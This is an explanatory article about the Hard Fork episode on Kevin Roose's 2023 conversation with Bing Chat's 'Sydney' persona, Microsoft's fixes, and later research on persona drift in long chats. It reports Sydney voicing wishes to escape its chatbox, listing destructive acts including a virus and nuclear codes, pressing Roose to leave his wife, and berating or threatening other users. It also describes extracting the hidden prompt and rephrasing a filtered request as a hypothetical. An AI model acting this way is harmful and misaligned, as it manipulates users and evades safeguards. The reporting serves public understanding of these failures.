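# Hard Fork's "The Bing Who Loved Me": Kevin Roose, Casey Newton and Bing's Sydney

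## The conversation and the episode

"The Bing Who Loved Me" is an episode of the technology podcast *Hard Fork*, which The New York Times released on 17 February 2023. Its first subject is a two-hour conversation that co-host Kevin Roose had three nights earlier with Bing Chat, the chatbot Microsoft had just added to its Bing search engine. The chatbot gave its name as Sydney, Microsoft's internal code name for it, described destructive things it might want to do, and repeatedly told Roose that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. The Times put the exchange on its front page (Fortune, 2023).

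This account of the episode is based on the show notes the Times published with it and on what Roose and his co-host, Casey Newton, said or wrote elsewhere, not on the recording or its transcript. The conversation with the chatbot is much better documented, because Roose published its text and described it in print and in interviews.

### The hosts

Roose had been a columnist at the Times since 2017, according to Roush in *Tech columnist Roose departing NY Times* (2026). Newton was for many years the Silicon Valley editor of The Verge, a technology news site, and in October 2020 he founded Platformer, a publication about technology and democracy. The two were friends. Roose recalled in *Leaving The Times*, a farewell essay of June 2026, that they first pitched the paper a three-host chat show about meme stocks, the metaverse and other trends of the early 2020s, and the Times turned it down.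 Then Kara Swisher, another technology journalist, left her Times podcast, and the paper gave Roose and Newton her feed. *Hard Fork*, named after a cryptocurrency term, began in October 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT a few weeks later, and the hosts came to focus almost entirely on AI.

The show was about four months old when Roose talked to Sydney. Its hosts left the Times in 2026 and now make *Machine Gods*, a twice-weekly AI program, with the American public broadcaster NPR, according to *Casey Newton and Kevin Roose Launch 'Machine Gods' AI Podcast With NPR* (2026).

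### Bing Chat

Microsoft launched Bing Chat on 7 February 2023 as part of a rebuilt search engine (Microsoft, 2023). It was meant to let people ask for help in ordinary sentences, such as with planning a trip or choosing a television, and then narrow the answer with further questions. The release was a limited preview, available only on desktop computers. A group of journalists and other testers had full access, while everyone else could try sample queries and join a waitlist. Microsoft planned to open the preview to millions of people within weeks. In November 2023, it renamed the product Copilot in Bing.

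Bing Chat ran on an OpenAI language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict the next words in a sequence. At the launch, Microsoft said only that the model was next-generation and more powerful than ChatGPT. By April, the company had identified it as GPT-4 in *The new Bing* (2023), a paper on the product's safeguards.

The same paper describes how the chatbot produced a reply. When a user sent a message, the model received it along with the recent conversation history, the top results of a web search, and what Microsoft calls the metaprompt, and used all of these to write its reply. The metaprompt is a set of standing instructions, hidden from the user, that steers the model's behavior. Microsoft gives the example of an instruction to use whatever language the user prefers. For each new message, the process ran again with the latest question and answer added to the history.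 An hour of talk about secret desires would therefore become part of the material for the next reply, whatever the next question was.

The metaprompt also contained the name Sydney. Within two days of the launch, users had got the chatbot to reveal its instructions, which addressed the model by that name and barred it from disclosing the name. The instructions were public by the time Roose had his conversation, and he had read them.

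Both hosts liked the product at first. Newton attended the launch at Microsoft's campus in Redmond, Washington, and in Platformer's *Microsoft kickstarts the AI arms race* he described a "once-in-a-generation opportunity" for the company to change how people search. Roose went further, announcing in a column headed "Bing (Yes, Bing) Just Made Search Interesting Again" that he was making Bing the default search engine on his desktop computer. He wrote that Google would have to fight to get him back. Next Big Idea Club later quoted his line about switching to Bing to contrast it with what followed. Roose knew that the new tools made mistakes, but he warned, in a passage that beSpacific excerpted, that "fixating on the areas where these tools fall short" meant missing what was remarkable about them.

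### The night of 14 February

Within a week, testers were posting odder results. In one widely shared exchange, a user asked where the second *Avatar* film was showing. The chatbot insisted the year was still 2022, called the user confused and rude, and asked for an apology. Roose told Derek Thompson, in an interview for The Ringer, that such screenshots had made him want to test the system's limits himself. He did so on Valentine's Day, a Tuesday, after he had cooked dinner and his wife had gone to bed.

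Roose began by asking the chatbot its name, and it answered "Bing." This and most of what follows comes from his column about the night, which The Irish Times reprinted as *I'm deeply frightened by Bing's artificial intelligence after testing it. Here's why* (2023). He next asked for its internal code name and operating instructions, which it politely declined to give. They then discussed abilities the chatbot lacked and might wish for. It wrote that it would like to see the northern lights and wondered how they would make it feel (BigDATAwire, 2023).

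The questions about limits caused the first friction. According to Pringle's account of the published transcript in *‘I want to be alive 😈’* (2023), the chatbot denied that it was stressed but said that inappropriate requests made it "feel sad and angry". As an example, it described users who had asked for jokes mocking people's religion, ethnicity or disability. It wrote that it had refused because such jokes were against its rules and its values. When Roose pressed it on Microsoft's rules, it asked whether they could change the topic.

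Roose instead introduced the psychologist Carl Jung's idea of a "shadow self", the part of the mind that a person hides and represses, where the darkest wishes lie. He asked the chatbot about its own. After some prodding, it wrote that if it had a shadow self, that self would be tired of being a chat mode, of its rules and of the Bing team's control, and would want to be free, powerful and alive. It also wrote of wanting to "escape the chatbox" and to destroy whatever it liked. At another point it listed reasons for wanting to be human, including that humans have senses, can travel and can dream.

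Roose then asked what acts would satisfy such a self. The chatbot listed hacking into computers, deleting data, and spreading propaganda and false information. He asked again, this time allowing for any action, however extreme, and the reply included engineering a deadly virus and persuading an engineer to hand over nuclear access codes. A safety filter appeared to delete that reply as soon as the chatbot finished writing it, and a generic error message replaced it. At some point after listing the destructive acts, the chatbot also, by Pringle's account, accused Roose of being manipulative for asking questions that led it away from positive answers.

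Much of this material answered a hypothetical question. In Roose's telling, the chatbot described what it would think if it had a shadow self, and what it would do if it could indulge one. Later accounts tended to leave out the hypothetical, starting with the Times's headline for the transcript, which quoted "I Want to Be Alive" without it. Roose pointed out that Bing Chat could write about the things it described but could not do any of them.

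The last stage had no such framing. Roose wrote that after about an hour, the chatbot said it wanted to tell him a secret, which was that its name was Sydney, not Bing. It called itself "a chat mode of OpenAI Codex", which is a model for writing computer code. Microsoft later said the underlying model was GPT-4, so the chatbot's description of itself was unreliable. The name was real, though no longer much of a secret. The chatbot then wrote "I'm Sydney, and I'm in love with you", which the podcast would use to open its show notes.

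Roose replied that he was happily married. The chatbot wrote back that he was married but did not love his spouse, and that he loved Sydney. When he mentioned the Valentine's dinner he and his spouse had just eaten, the chatbot answered that it had been boring and that the couple did not love each other. It said it loved him because he was the first person to listen to it. He tried several times to change the subject, but the chatbot returned to it each time.

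Near the end, Roose tested whether the chatbot could still do the work Microsoft had built it for by asking for help buying a rake for his lawn. It complied at once, with points to consider and a series of links. Then it returned to its earlier theme, and in the final exchange of the night it asked him whether he believed, trusted and liked it. The search function still worked even though the tone of the conversation had gone badly wrong, and one ordinary request was not enough to correct it.

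Roose's accounts differ on how much of the conversation was love talk. In his column, the subject comes up after about an hour and fills much of the next hour, which would be close to half the conversation. He told Thompson it was roughly the last third.

### Publication

Roose interviewed Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, about the exchange on Wednesday 15 February, before writing his column. The column came out the next day under the headline *A Conversation With Bing’s Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (2023), and the Times published the transcript of about 10,000 words separately as *Bing’s A.I. Chat*.

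In the column, Roose wrote that Bing had shown "a kind of split personality". He and most other journalists had encountered one side, which he called Search Bing, in their first tests. He compared it to a cheerful and slightly unreliable reference librarian. The other side, Sydney, emerged when a user kept the conversation going and steered it away from searches toward personal matters, and he compared it to a moody teenager trapped inside a second-rate search engine. He withdrew his endorsement from the week before but said he was still impressed by the technology. He also acknowledged that he had pushed the chatbot out of its comfort zone, which his critics later emphasized.

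Other outlets quickly picked up the story and emphasized different parts of the transcript. Fox News led with the nuclear codes and the virus. Pringle's Fortune article, published early that Friday, mentioned Sydney's declarations of love and wish to escape in its headline.

### The episode

*Hard Fork* released its episode that same Friday, one day after the column. The full title, *The Bing Who Loved Me + Elon Rewrites the Algorithm* (2023), plays on the James Bond title *The Spy Who Loved Me*. The episode runs 61 minutes and 20 seconds. Besides Sydney, it covers the declining quality of online advertising and Elon Musk's effort to become the most popular user of Twitter, which he had bought the previous autumn. According to the reading list The New York Times attached to the episode, Musk had ordered changes to Twitter's algorithm after his posts did less well than he wanted.

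The two guests were Zoë Schiffer, managing editor of Newton's publication Platformer, and Tiffany Hsu, a Times technology reporter who covered misinformation and disinformation. The notes do not list which segments they joined, but neither is introduced as a chatbot specialist, and they seem more likely to have been invited for the other two subjects. The brief notes on Sydney describe the conversation as "romantic and bizarre" and preview an explanation of why Microsoft's search tool "appears more powerful — and unsettling — than we thought". The only further reading they list on the subject is Roose's column.

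The episode was the second of three in a row that led with Bing. The first, *Bing’s Revenge + Google’s AI Faceplant*, came out on 10 February, three days after the launch. Its guests, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and Kevin Scott of Microsoft, came from the two companies behind Bing Chat. Its notes present the new Bing as the start of a new era in search and contrast it with Google's rival chatbot, Bard, whose botched preview had sent the company's shares down 7 percent. The next week's episode covered Roose's night with Bing Chat. Within days of appearing on the show, Scott was answering Roose's questions about why the chatbot had declared its love.

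The third episode, on 24 February, was *Kevin Killed Sydney + Reddit’s C.E.O. Defends Section 230* (2023). It is nine minutes shorter, and its guest was Steve Huffman of Reddit, who came to discuss the American law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. The hosts had moved on from the Bing conversation itself to how to talk about such systems at all. According to the notes, the chatbot is neither sentient nor only "glorified autocomplete". The reading list from The New York Times includes a Washington Post reporter's account of asking the chatbot for its opinion of Roose, and news of the restrictions that Microsoft had placed on Bing Chat since the column appeared. These restrictions, which included a cap on the length of conversations, presumably account for the title.

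## What Roose and Newton concluded, and what their critics answered

When The Daily, its main news podcast, rebroadcast the episode, The New York Times wrote that both hosts would discuss why Bing Chat seemed more powerful and more unsettling than they had first believed. There is little else on record about Newton's own view of Sydney, and his Platformer article on the launch predates Roose's conversation. Roose made the detailed argument in his column and in a series of interviews over the following weeks.

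### The hosts' conclusions

"More powerful" was meant as praise. Roose told The Ringer that after a week of testing he believed Microsoft's claim that its model was stronger than ChatGPT, and that it was the most advanced conversational AI he had encountered. In March 2023 he gave an example to Rufus Griscom, host of the Next Big Idea podcast. He had asked Bing to compare top-rated electric bikes and note which would fit in the trunk of his car, and it did, something no search engine had ever done for him. His view of Bing had changed on Valentine's Day, in what he called one of the biggest changes of opinion of his career.

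Roose's main charge was that Microsoft had not meant to build the chatbot he encountered. "Something is not right," he said on The Daily that week, according to the notes to The New York Times' *The Online Search Wars Got Scary. Fast*. He told The Ringer that Microsoft was "clearly surprised" when he described the conversation to the company before publication, and he told Griscom that it could not explain why this had happened.

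The chatbot's hidden instructions support him. Sean McGregor's *How to Understand Large Language Models through Improv* (2023), a post for the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of AI failures, reprints the list that users had extracted. The list required the model to keep the name Sydney secret, be positive, and avoid controversial or off-topic replies. McGregor cautions that a chatbot's account of its instructions may not match the real ones, but if the list is roughly right, the love talk broke several of them.

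Roose and Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery and had also talked with Sydney for two hours, both came away thinking Google's search business was less threatened than before, according to Axios' *Tech gurus call AI frightening, mind-blowing*.

### Influence, errors and sentience

In his first column on Bing, Roose treated mistakes as the technology's known weakness. In the second, he wrote that he no longer thought factual errors were the biggest problem. He worried that such systems would learn to influence people, sometimes persuading them to do destructive things, and might eventually be able to carry out dangerous acts themselves.

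Roose had tested half a dozen advanced chatbots and knew in some detail how they worked. When the Google engineer Blake Lemoine claimed in 2022 that the company's LaMDA model was sentient, Roose had rolled his eyes. Even so, he had trouble sleeping after talking to Sydney. If the conversation could affect him that way, it might affect others more, and he asked Griscom to imagine the same technology in the hands of someone lonely, depressed or prone to violence.

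Roose wrote that he knew Sydney was not sentient. He said it might have behaved as it did because it was drawing on science fiction in which an AI seduces a human, or because his own questions about dark fantasies made an unhinged answer more likely.

Ben Thompson had reached a similar conclusion. He had first treated the chatbot's quarrel over the *Avatar* film as another factual error, but a day later he wrote in Stratechery that "the entire focus on facts" was missing the point. The columnist Parmy Olson, in *Worse than wrong, Microsoft’s ‘Sydney’ is too convincing*, also said that Bing was nowhere near sentient, but as her headline suggests, she was more concerned about how convincing it was.

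The fear that a chatbot's fluent text could talk people into harmful acts was a forecast, and Roose's conversation gave it little support. Sydney unnerved him but did not persuade him of anything. He told it that he was not in love with it and kept trying to change the subject. The conversation is good evidence that such text can upset a reader who knows exactly how a machine produced it.

### The critics' case

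Roose's main critics agreed with him about sentience. They objected to how he had got his material and how he had presented it.

McGregor explained the transcript by comparing it to improvised theater, where actors follow the "Yes, and" rule of accepting whatever their partner establishes and adding to it. A language model does something similar when it uses statistics to extend a conversation, so each message from Roose helped define the character that answered him.

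When Roose guessed that the code name was Sydney, the chatbot replied "How did you know that?", although it had been instructed to keep the name secret. People usually respond that way when someone guesses their name, and this conversational pattern outweighed the rule. The chatbot also told a story about refusing to write hurtful jokes. One of the extracted instructions was to decline jokes that could hurt a group of people, so the "memory" was probably that rule turned into an anecdote.

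McGregor applied the same idea to the safety filter. He presumed that the filter's stock refusal became part of the conversation history. The model would then play a character who had just refused, and it did start writing that it felt uncomfortable and wanted to change the subject. McGregor said Microsoft had created Sydney and Roose "made it Sydney noir" by continuing to ask, which made the refusal a smaller part of the text and the dark material a larger one.

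McGregor thought Roose's messages were "innocent enough", but the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz disagreed. His roundup of the week's news, *AI #1* (2023), covers the conversation under a heading that accuses the reporter of lying to and manipulating his source. As Mowshowitz described it, the filter deleted the chatbot's first list of destructive acts, so Roose asked again, this time as a hypothetical that broke no rules, and got a list that stayed on the screen. When further questions led the chatbot to call him pushy and ask him to leave it alone, Roose apologized, asked whether they could be friends, and moved on to its favorite Microsoft and OpenAI employees. Mowshowitz thought this was exactly how reporters get information out of people.

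Mike Solana wrote in Pirate Wires, a newsletter on technology and politics, that Roose had been "making scary faces in a mirror". His best example comes from Roose's questions about employees. The chatbot had named three supposed colleagues, Alice, Bob and Carol. When Roose doubted the names, it claimed they were aliases and asked whether he thought that was fair. Roose replied that it was not and asked how the chatbot felt. It repeated his words almost exactly and added that it felt bad.

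Solana also complained that Roose never told readers how the system worked. This is a fair criticism of Roose's introduction to the transcript, where he says Sydney declared its love "out of nowhere" and doesn't explain language models. It is less fair to the column, where he explains that the models guess at suitable answers, though mostly in the closing paragraphs. Many people probably saw neither, only Roose's tweet about the "disturbing" conversation, for which Solana counted 4.2 million impressions.

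But Solana's explanation was worse. He described the chatbot as running keyword searches on earlier conversations and "googling itself" to find out what Sydney disliked. Bing Chat could search the web, but the model could write a frightening story about AI without looking any up.

### Whether provocation excuses the product

Solana argued that Roose wanted a frightening robot story and got one, so "Bing worked." This argument holds up better for some parts of the conversation than for others.

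The critics' objection holds up best for the shadow self. The chatbot first answered that it probably had no such thing and was "just a chat mode". Roose asked it to try anyway and to be as unfiltered as possible. It agreed, but warned him that what followed was "not the real me" and only an experiment. It then wrote the lines about wanting to be free and alive. Mowshowitz considered this a very good response to the request, and it is hard to disagree, since a program that can write fiction should be able to write a villain's monologue when asked.

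Even so, Microsoft seems to have expected users to try this sort of thing. One of the extracted instructions covers a user who "creates a condition to rationalize harmful content", such as testing or acting. In such cases the model was to add a short disclaimer if the content was harmless, and otherwise to offer a harmless alternative. The monologue was harmless, but the replies about a deadly virus and nuclear codes were not, and the filter caught those only after the model had written them.

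Roose later took an interest in another explanation for the dark persona, the "Waluigi effect", which the notes to his March 2023 interview with Probably Science (2023) list among the topics. The idea, named after a villainous double in Nintendo's Mario games, is that training a model to play a well-behaved character also makes it easier to bring out the opposite character. According to Mowshowitz, Ben Thompson had brought out a persona called Venom by asking Sydney to imagine an AI that was its opposite.

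The declarations of love are a harder case for the critics, though Roose's phrase "out of nowhere" overstates how sudden they were. He had earlier asked the chatbot whether they could be friends, and just before the first declaration he told it "i trust you and i like you!" It offered him a question, a secret or a hug, and he suggested a secret it had never told anyone. A romantic confession is a plausible next step there, and McGregor points out that the internet is full of similar exchanges.

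The next part of the conversation fits the improv comparison less well. Roose said he did not believe the chatbot, then that the conversation was weird, then that it was making him uncomfortable. He brought up the chatbot's new responsibilities at Bing, movies and programming languages. An improviser would have accepted at least one of these openings. The chatbot turned each of them back to love, and its answer about programming languages ended with a wish to learn "the language of love". When Roose promised that he was not in love with it, it still mirrored his style but reversed his meaning: "I promise you, you are in love with me!"

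McGregor answers that the earlier conversation had primed the model to get stuck. That is probably correct, since an hour of intimate talk outweighs a single question about movies, but getting stuck is still a fault. Solana wondered whether the love talk was a built-in response to users who seemed depressed, and conceded that the chatbot seemed "sort of broken".

The critics do have a point about the end of the conversation. After helping Roose with the rake, the chatbot asked whether he wanted to talk about something else. He replied that he did not, "but i get the feeling you do", which invited it to start again. Ben Thompson had found that Sydney tended to revert to ordinary Bing after a search result, apparently because the latest answer had the most influence on the next one. Roose's rake question seems to have had the same effect until his reply reversed it.

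The *Avatar* exchange involved no persona. *Bing Unbound*, a roundup of such incidents, recounts that the user had only asked for showtimes for a film that had come out in December 2022. When the user corrected the year, the chatbot asked for an apology, suggested that the user's phone might have a virus, and eventually wrote "You have not been a good user" and "I have been a good Bing". According to the extracted instructions, the model's own knowledge stopped at some point in 2021, which probably explains the wrong year, but it does not explain the hostility. The exchange also blurs Roose's distinction between errors and influence, because the chatbot was pressuring a person to accept a factual error.

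Marvin von Hagen's case falls in between. Unlike an ordinary user looking for movie times, he had published Sydney's rules on Twitter. The chatbot found his tweets, called him a "potential threat to my integrity and confidentiality" and wrote "My rules are more important than not harming you". If publishing the rules was provocation, it happened earlier and outside the chat, and Bing's web search brought it into the conversation. Time magazine built an article about Sydney around him.

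Solana complained that most of the popular Sydney screenshots were badly cropped or impossible to verify, and Mowshowitz noticed that in one of them the user had lied to the chatbot and baited it. Both gave Roose credit for publishing a complete transcript.

A user who asks for a dark character has little reason to complain when one appears, but a user who asks the chatbot to stop, or who corrects a date, has more. McGregor, who did not offer his comparison as a defense of Microsoft, advised readers to treat everything a chatbot writes as the intentional product of the company responsible for it. Mowshowitz scorned the reporter but still listed the replies to von Hagen and the *Avatar* user as worrying behavior that nobody had intended.

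### Roose's later views

*What happened next when a chatbot told me to leave my wife*, which Roose published in February 2024, a year after his Sydney column, called that column probably the most consequential thing he would ever write. Roose complained that chatbots had become too dull because companies had stripped them of anything like a strong personality. He had heard that engineers at one company listed "don't break up Kevin Roose's marriage" as their top priority for a release. He still thought Microsoft had been right to rein Sydney in, but he regretted that his experience had fueled such a backlash, and he rejected the choice between "lawless AI homewreckers and censorious AI drones". He also noted that chatbots were not seducing users en masse, so by his own account the broader danger had not arrived.

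Roose returned to the subject in August 2024 in The New York Times' *How Do You Change a Chatbot's Mind?* For months after the Sydney story, readers had been sending him screenshots of chatbots that turned oddly hostile when his name came up. One user asked a version of Meta's Llama 3, a model with no connection to Bing, how it felt about him. It replied with several paragraphs of ranting that ended "I hate Kevin Roose", according to the excerpt in Longreads. Roose thought the models had learned from the web to associate him with the end of a well-known chatbot and so, in his words, "saw me as a threat".

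The web developer Baldur Bjarnason objected to that last step, arguing that the rant showed only that the internet was full of people who disliked Kevin Roose. He and Roose agree that the hostility came from text the models had absorbed, and the AI researcher Mark Riedl told Roose much the same, calling chatbots "highly suggestible". Bjarnason is right that "threat" suggests a motive when an association would be enough to explain the rant. But his explanation is also a guess, because the text could just as easily have been articles about Sydney's fate as insults aimed at Roose. Roose and his critics had the same argument in February 2023, when he also described a statistical pattern as if it were a state of mind.

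By October 2026 the hosts were setting out a joint position on AI in general, which they called "AI realism". They wrote that they had "always resisted being doomer journalists", according to *Casey Newton and Kevin Roose Launch 'Machine Gods' AI Podcast With NPR*. They acknowledged public worry that chatbots may harm children, which is close to Roose's 2023 fear for lonely users. They also promised to take warnings of catastrophe from AI lab employees seriously, and cited the OpenAI agents that had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In his Sydney column, Roose had mentioned AI carrying out dangerous acts of its own only as something that might eventually happen.

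## Microsoft's explanation and its cap on conversation length

Microsoft first publicly explained the chatbot's behavior on the night of 15 February 2023, a day after Roose's conversation and a day before his column, in a post titled *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week*. The post was mostly upbeat. Microsoft said that 71 percent of testers had given the AI-written answers a thumbs up, and that some people were using the chatbot for "social entertainment", which it admitted it had not fully envisioned. However, Microsoft wrote that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing Chat could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies that were unhelpful or out of line with its "designed tone".

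### The two causes

Microsoft named two causes. A very long session could confuse the model about which question it was answering, so the company was thinking of adding a tool to clear the conversation. The model also tended to copy the user's tone, which could lead to "a style we didn't intend". Microsoft said this took a lot of prompting and that most users would never run into it. It thanked the people who were testing the chatbot's limits and mentioned "a few 2 hour chat sessions", which is how long Roose and Ben Thompson had each spent with Sydney.

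Copying the user's tone may explain Bing's dark fantasies, which Roose had asked for, but not its declarations of love, which continued after he objected. The better explanation for those is that Bing lost track of which message it was answering.

In an Associated Press story, NBC DFW's *Bing's AI Chatbot Has Insulted People's Looks and Compared Them to Hitler*, Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan called it "disingenuous" for Microsoft to suggest that the failures were only a matter of tone, since the chatbot sometimes defamed people and could suggest that users harm others. Bing Chat told the AP's reporter that it had evidence tying him to a murder in the 1990s, which supports Narayanan's point because the claim was false regardless of its tone.

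Later in February, Mikhail Parakhin, Microsoft's head of advertising and web services, described the confusion more precisely. The company had begun tagging the parts of the model's input so that it could distinguish the user's words from search results and its own earlier replies. According to gHacks' *Bing Chat AI's new tagging system improves interactions significantly* (2023), the untagged version sometimes confused the user's statements with the chatbot's. This is a serious problem for a program that works by continuing a text, because if it treats a user's complaint as its own, the natural continuation is more complaining.

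### How a conversation outweighs its instructions

Microsoft relied on the metaprompt to keep replies within its rules, but the metaprompt was only one of the model's four inputs. It stayed the same length while the conversation history grew with every reply.

As an invented example, suppose the metaprompt is 600 words long and each turn adds 150 words to the history, leaving aside search results and the newest question. For the first reply, the instructions are all the text the model has. By the fifth, four earlier turns have added 600 words, so the instructions are half the text. Their share falls to 22 percent at turn 15 and 6 percent at turn 60.

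The content of the conversation history matters as well as its length. If one of the chatbot's instructions is to stay positive, but the user spends ten turns asking about its resentments, the model's context for the eleventh reply contains one instruction to stay positive and ten resentful replies of its own. Another resentful reply is then more likely than a cheerful one, and it makes further resentment more likely in later replies.

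Word counts are only a rough guide, because a language model does not give every word equal weight. Microsoft also sent the model only the "recent" history, so the oldest turns would presumably drop out of a long enough session. But Li and colleagues measured a similar effect in 2024, when they had LLaMA-2-70B talk to itself. It drifted significantly from its assigned personality within eight rounds, according to *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026). One explanation they offered, summarized in *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), is that the model's attention to its original instructions weakens as the conversation grows.

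Stronger methods than a written instruction also lose their effect over a conversation. The method in *DIAL* (2026) steers a model's internal processing toward a chosen concept at every step as it writes, but the concept still weakened over ten turns. In a related version that relied on a written cue, the concept disappeared from the second turn onward when the cue appeared only in the first.

### The cap and its loosening

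The Times reported that week that Microsoft was considering limits on the length of conversations. Early on Friday 17 February, *Microsoft may limit how long people can talk to its ChatGPT-powered Bing* (Prakash, 2023) repeated the news and listed other ideas the company was trying, such as letting users restart a conversation or adjust its tone.

Microsoft announced the cap the same day in *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat*. The cap limited users to 5 turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn was one question and one reply. After the fifth turn, Bing Chat asked the user to start a new topic. Clicking a broom icon cleared the context, so the model began the next session without the previous conversation. Microsoft wrote that the vast majority of users found what they wanted within five turns and that only about 1 percent of chats had 50 or more messages.

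*Hard Fork* also released its episode that day, but the hosts had probably recorded it earlier. *Microsoft’s new AI chatbot has been saying some ‘crazy and unhinged things’* (2023), an NPR report published by WHYY, quotes Roose as saying on the podcast that he "couldn't sleep last night" because he was thinking about the conversation. If he meant the night of 14 February, the hosts recorded the episode two days before the cap.

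Roose told The Ringer that Microsoft first limited conversations to 11 responses, he thought, and then to five. Microsoft's post does not mention the earlier limit, and Endicott (2023), in *Bing Chat now supports 15 chats per session and 150 per day*, describes five turns as the first limit. Microsoft was changing the product daily, so some testers may have had a limit that the company never announced.

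Bing Chat also stopped talking about itself. When asked how it worked or what rules it followed, it now answered "I'm sorry but I prefer not to continue this conversation" and added that it was still learning, according to O'Brien's AP report, *Microsoft to launch Bing chatbot on smartphones after curbing its wayward A.I.* (2023). Roose found that it would no longer discuss its "feelings", its programming or its limitations, which had taken up most of his first hour with Sydney.

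Microsoft began to loosen the cap after four days. It said in *The new Bing and Edge – Increasing Limits on Chat Sessions* that it had set the cap in response to "a handful of cases", that many users had asked for longer chats, and that it intended to bring them back. The technology site Neowin reported on the later changes, starting with *Bing Chat now supports 100 daily turns in Microsoft's latest update* (2023).

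| Date in 2023 | Turns per session | Turns per day | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 February | 5 | 50 | Microsoft |
| 21 February | 6 | 60 | Microsoft |
| 24 February | 6 | 100 | Neowin |
| 4 March | 8 | 100 | Neowin |
| 7 March | 8 | 120 | Neowin |
| 8 March | 10 | 120 | Neowin |
| 13 March | 15 | 150 | Neowin |
| 25–26 March (a test, later made permanent) | 20 | 200 | Neowin |
| 1 June | 30 | 300 | Neowin |

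According to Endicott's *Bing Chat limits have been raised to 10 chats per session*, the session limit fell back to six for a day in early March by mistake, and Parakhin apologized. The table does not show this drop.

Parakhin explained that Microsoft had to introduce the tagging system before a new set of instructions called "Prompt v96", and v96 before it could allow more turns. Prompt v96 changed the chatbot's tone of voice and relaxed some constraints. It started to reach users on 28 February, and Microsoft raised the session limit within days. That same week, it also added a switch that let users choose between precise, balanced and creative replies.

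The final limit of 30 turns was twice the length at which Microsoft had first reported trouble, so by June the company evidently trusted these changes more than the cap. In September Parakhin wrote that "Nobody hits 30", according to Search Engine Roundtable (2023). He said the limit was mostly meant to slow down bots and remind people to start a new conversation when they changed the subject.

### Whether the cap was a good remedy

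Microsoft could impose the cap faster than it could retrain the model or rewrite its instructions, and did so three days after Roose's conversation and one day after his column. The cap also directly limited the buildup of conversation that led to Sydney's behavior. Sydney declared its love after about an hour, when the model had thousands of words of intimate conversation to continue, and nobody could build up that much in five turns of ordinary length.

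Microsoft's claim that the cap would affect few people is weaker. Its 1 percent figure counted chats of 50 or more messages, which is 25 turns, five times the new limit, if questions and replies each count as a message. A company spokesperson gave Prakash a more useful figure just before the cap, saying that 90 percent of chats had fewer than 15 messages. By the same count, the other 10 percent ran to at least seven or eight turns. Chats of six or seven turns would also have exceeded the limit, so the cap would have cut short more than one chat in ten, in a preview with about a million testers. The share of users who would hit it at some point was presumably higher, since one person has many chats.

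Many of those users were unhappy, and Endicott's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further* reported a backlash on social media. Ars Technica wrote that Microsoft had "lobotomized" the chatbot, in an article excerpted in the blog post *Microsoft limits long conversations to address “concerns being raised”*. A reader commenting on 3DTested's *Microsoft is Slowly Bringing Bing Chat Back* had finally got an invitation, but found the product "completely boring and useless now" because it would no longer answer even "How are you?"

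Some of this was disappointment that an entertaining character had gone. Popular Science's *Microsoft changes Bing chatbot restrictions after much AI-generated weirdness* quotes Peter Yang, a product manager at Roblox, who found it funny that people wanted connection from a system built to provide answers. But the restrictions also made the chatbot less useful for practical tasks. Coding or formatting a document usually takes several rounds of correction, and Tech Newsday's *Microsoft increases Bing Chat’s session limit* (2023) called the chatbot "completely ineffectual" for such jobs under the low cap. Windows Latest (2023) found that Microsoft had also switched off some features, including one for creating questionnaires, and called the result "very dumbed down".

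The more serious objection is that length was only part of the problem. The chatbot compared the AP's reporter to Hitler in a long conversation, but the AP also found that it became defensive after just a handful of questions about its past mistakes. The quarrel over the *Avatar* film began with a request for showtimes. Both could still happen within a five-turn limit, although the limit does end the quarrel sooner.

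The cap also did little to stop people who wanted the dark persona and knew how to ask for it. Popular Science noted that many ways of getting around a chatbot's rules relied on a long series of messages, which the five-turn limit made much harder, but it expected determined users to find other ways. They did, and some kept summoning Sydney in short sessions, since the cap on turns did not limit how much they could put into one message.

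The rule against self-discussion suited these short exchanges better than the cap did, because so many of them began with questions about Bing's errors, rules or feelings. It was also more annoying. A user could get around the cap by clicking on the broom and starting again, but the chatbot still wouldn't explain what it was. Together, the two restrictions were reasonable as an emergency measure, and Microsoft seems to have agreed that they were no more than that, since it started to undo the cap within a week.

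### Long conversations since 2023

Language models have improved a great deal since Sydney, but their character can still drift during a conversation. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) identified a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to its usual helpful-assistant character, and measured how far the model moved away from it as a conversation went on. The paper tested three openly available models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, with other AI models playing the user. All three drifted consistently in conversations that resembled therapy or dealt with the philosophy of AI. Llama drifted most when discussing whether an AI has inner experience and least when helping with writing.

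Roose's conversation combined both risky subjects, because he asked an AI about its nature and hidden desires in the sympathetic manner of a therapist. The results suggest that an equally long session about electric bikes would have gone much better, and that Microsoft's first explanation overemphasized the number of questions. They also give some support, after the fact, to the unpopular rule against Bing discussing itself, though the three models are different from the one behind Bing Chat.

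Drift can also level off. *Drift No More?* (2025) reports experiments in which models moved away from the user's original instructions at first, then settled at a steady distance. Simple reminders of the goal reduced that distance. This counts against a turn cap as a long-term solution. Once drift has leveled off, stopping the conversation at turn 30 prevents little further drift, whereas a reminder reduces it and lets the user carry on.

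Models also do worse at ordinary tasks in long conversations, even without a persona. Windows Central describes a study by Microsoft Research and Salesforce in which models' aptitude fell by 15 percent when a task was spread over several turns, while their unreliability, or how much the results varied between attempts, rose by 112 percent. The models tended to answer before the user had finished explaining and then build on that first answer. This is a milder version of what happened to Roose, whose chatbot also kept building on what it had already written.

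The most worrying evidence comes from OpenAI, which acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that ChatGPT's safeguards were less reliable in long interactions, where "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when a user first mentions suicide, but after many messages over a long period it might give an answer that broke its own rules. Such a user is much closer to the lonely or depressed person Roose worried about in 2023 than to Roose himself, and is also likely to talk to a chatbot at length.

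Instead of capping turns, OpenAI had ChatGPT encourage users to take a break during very long sessions, and it worked on the model. It later reported that an updated GPT-5 was more than 95 percent reliable in longer and more difficult conversations, according to The Decoder. OpenAI was still making changes in May 2026. Its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes updates meant to catch signs of danger that emerge only gradually over a conversation.

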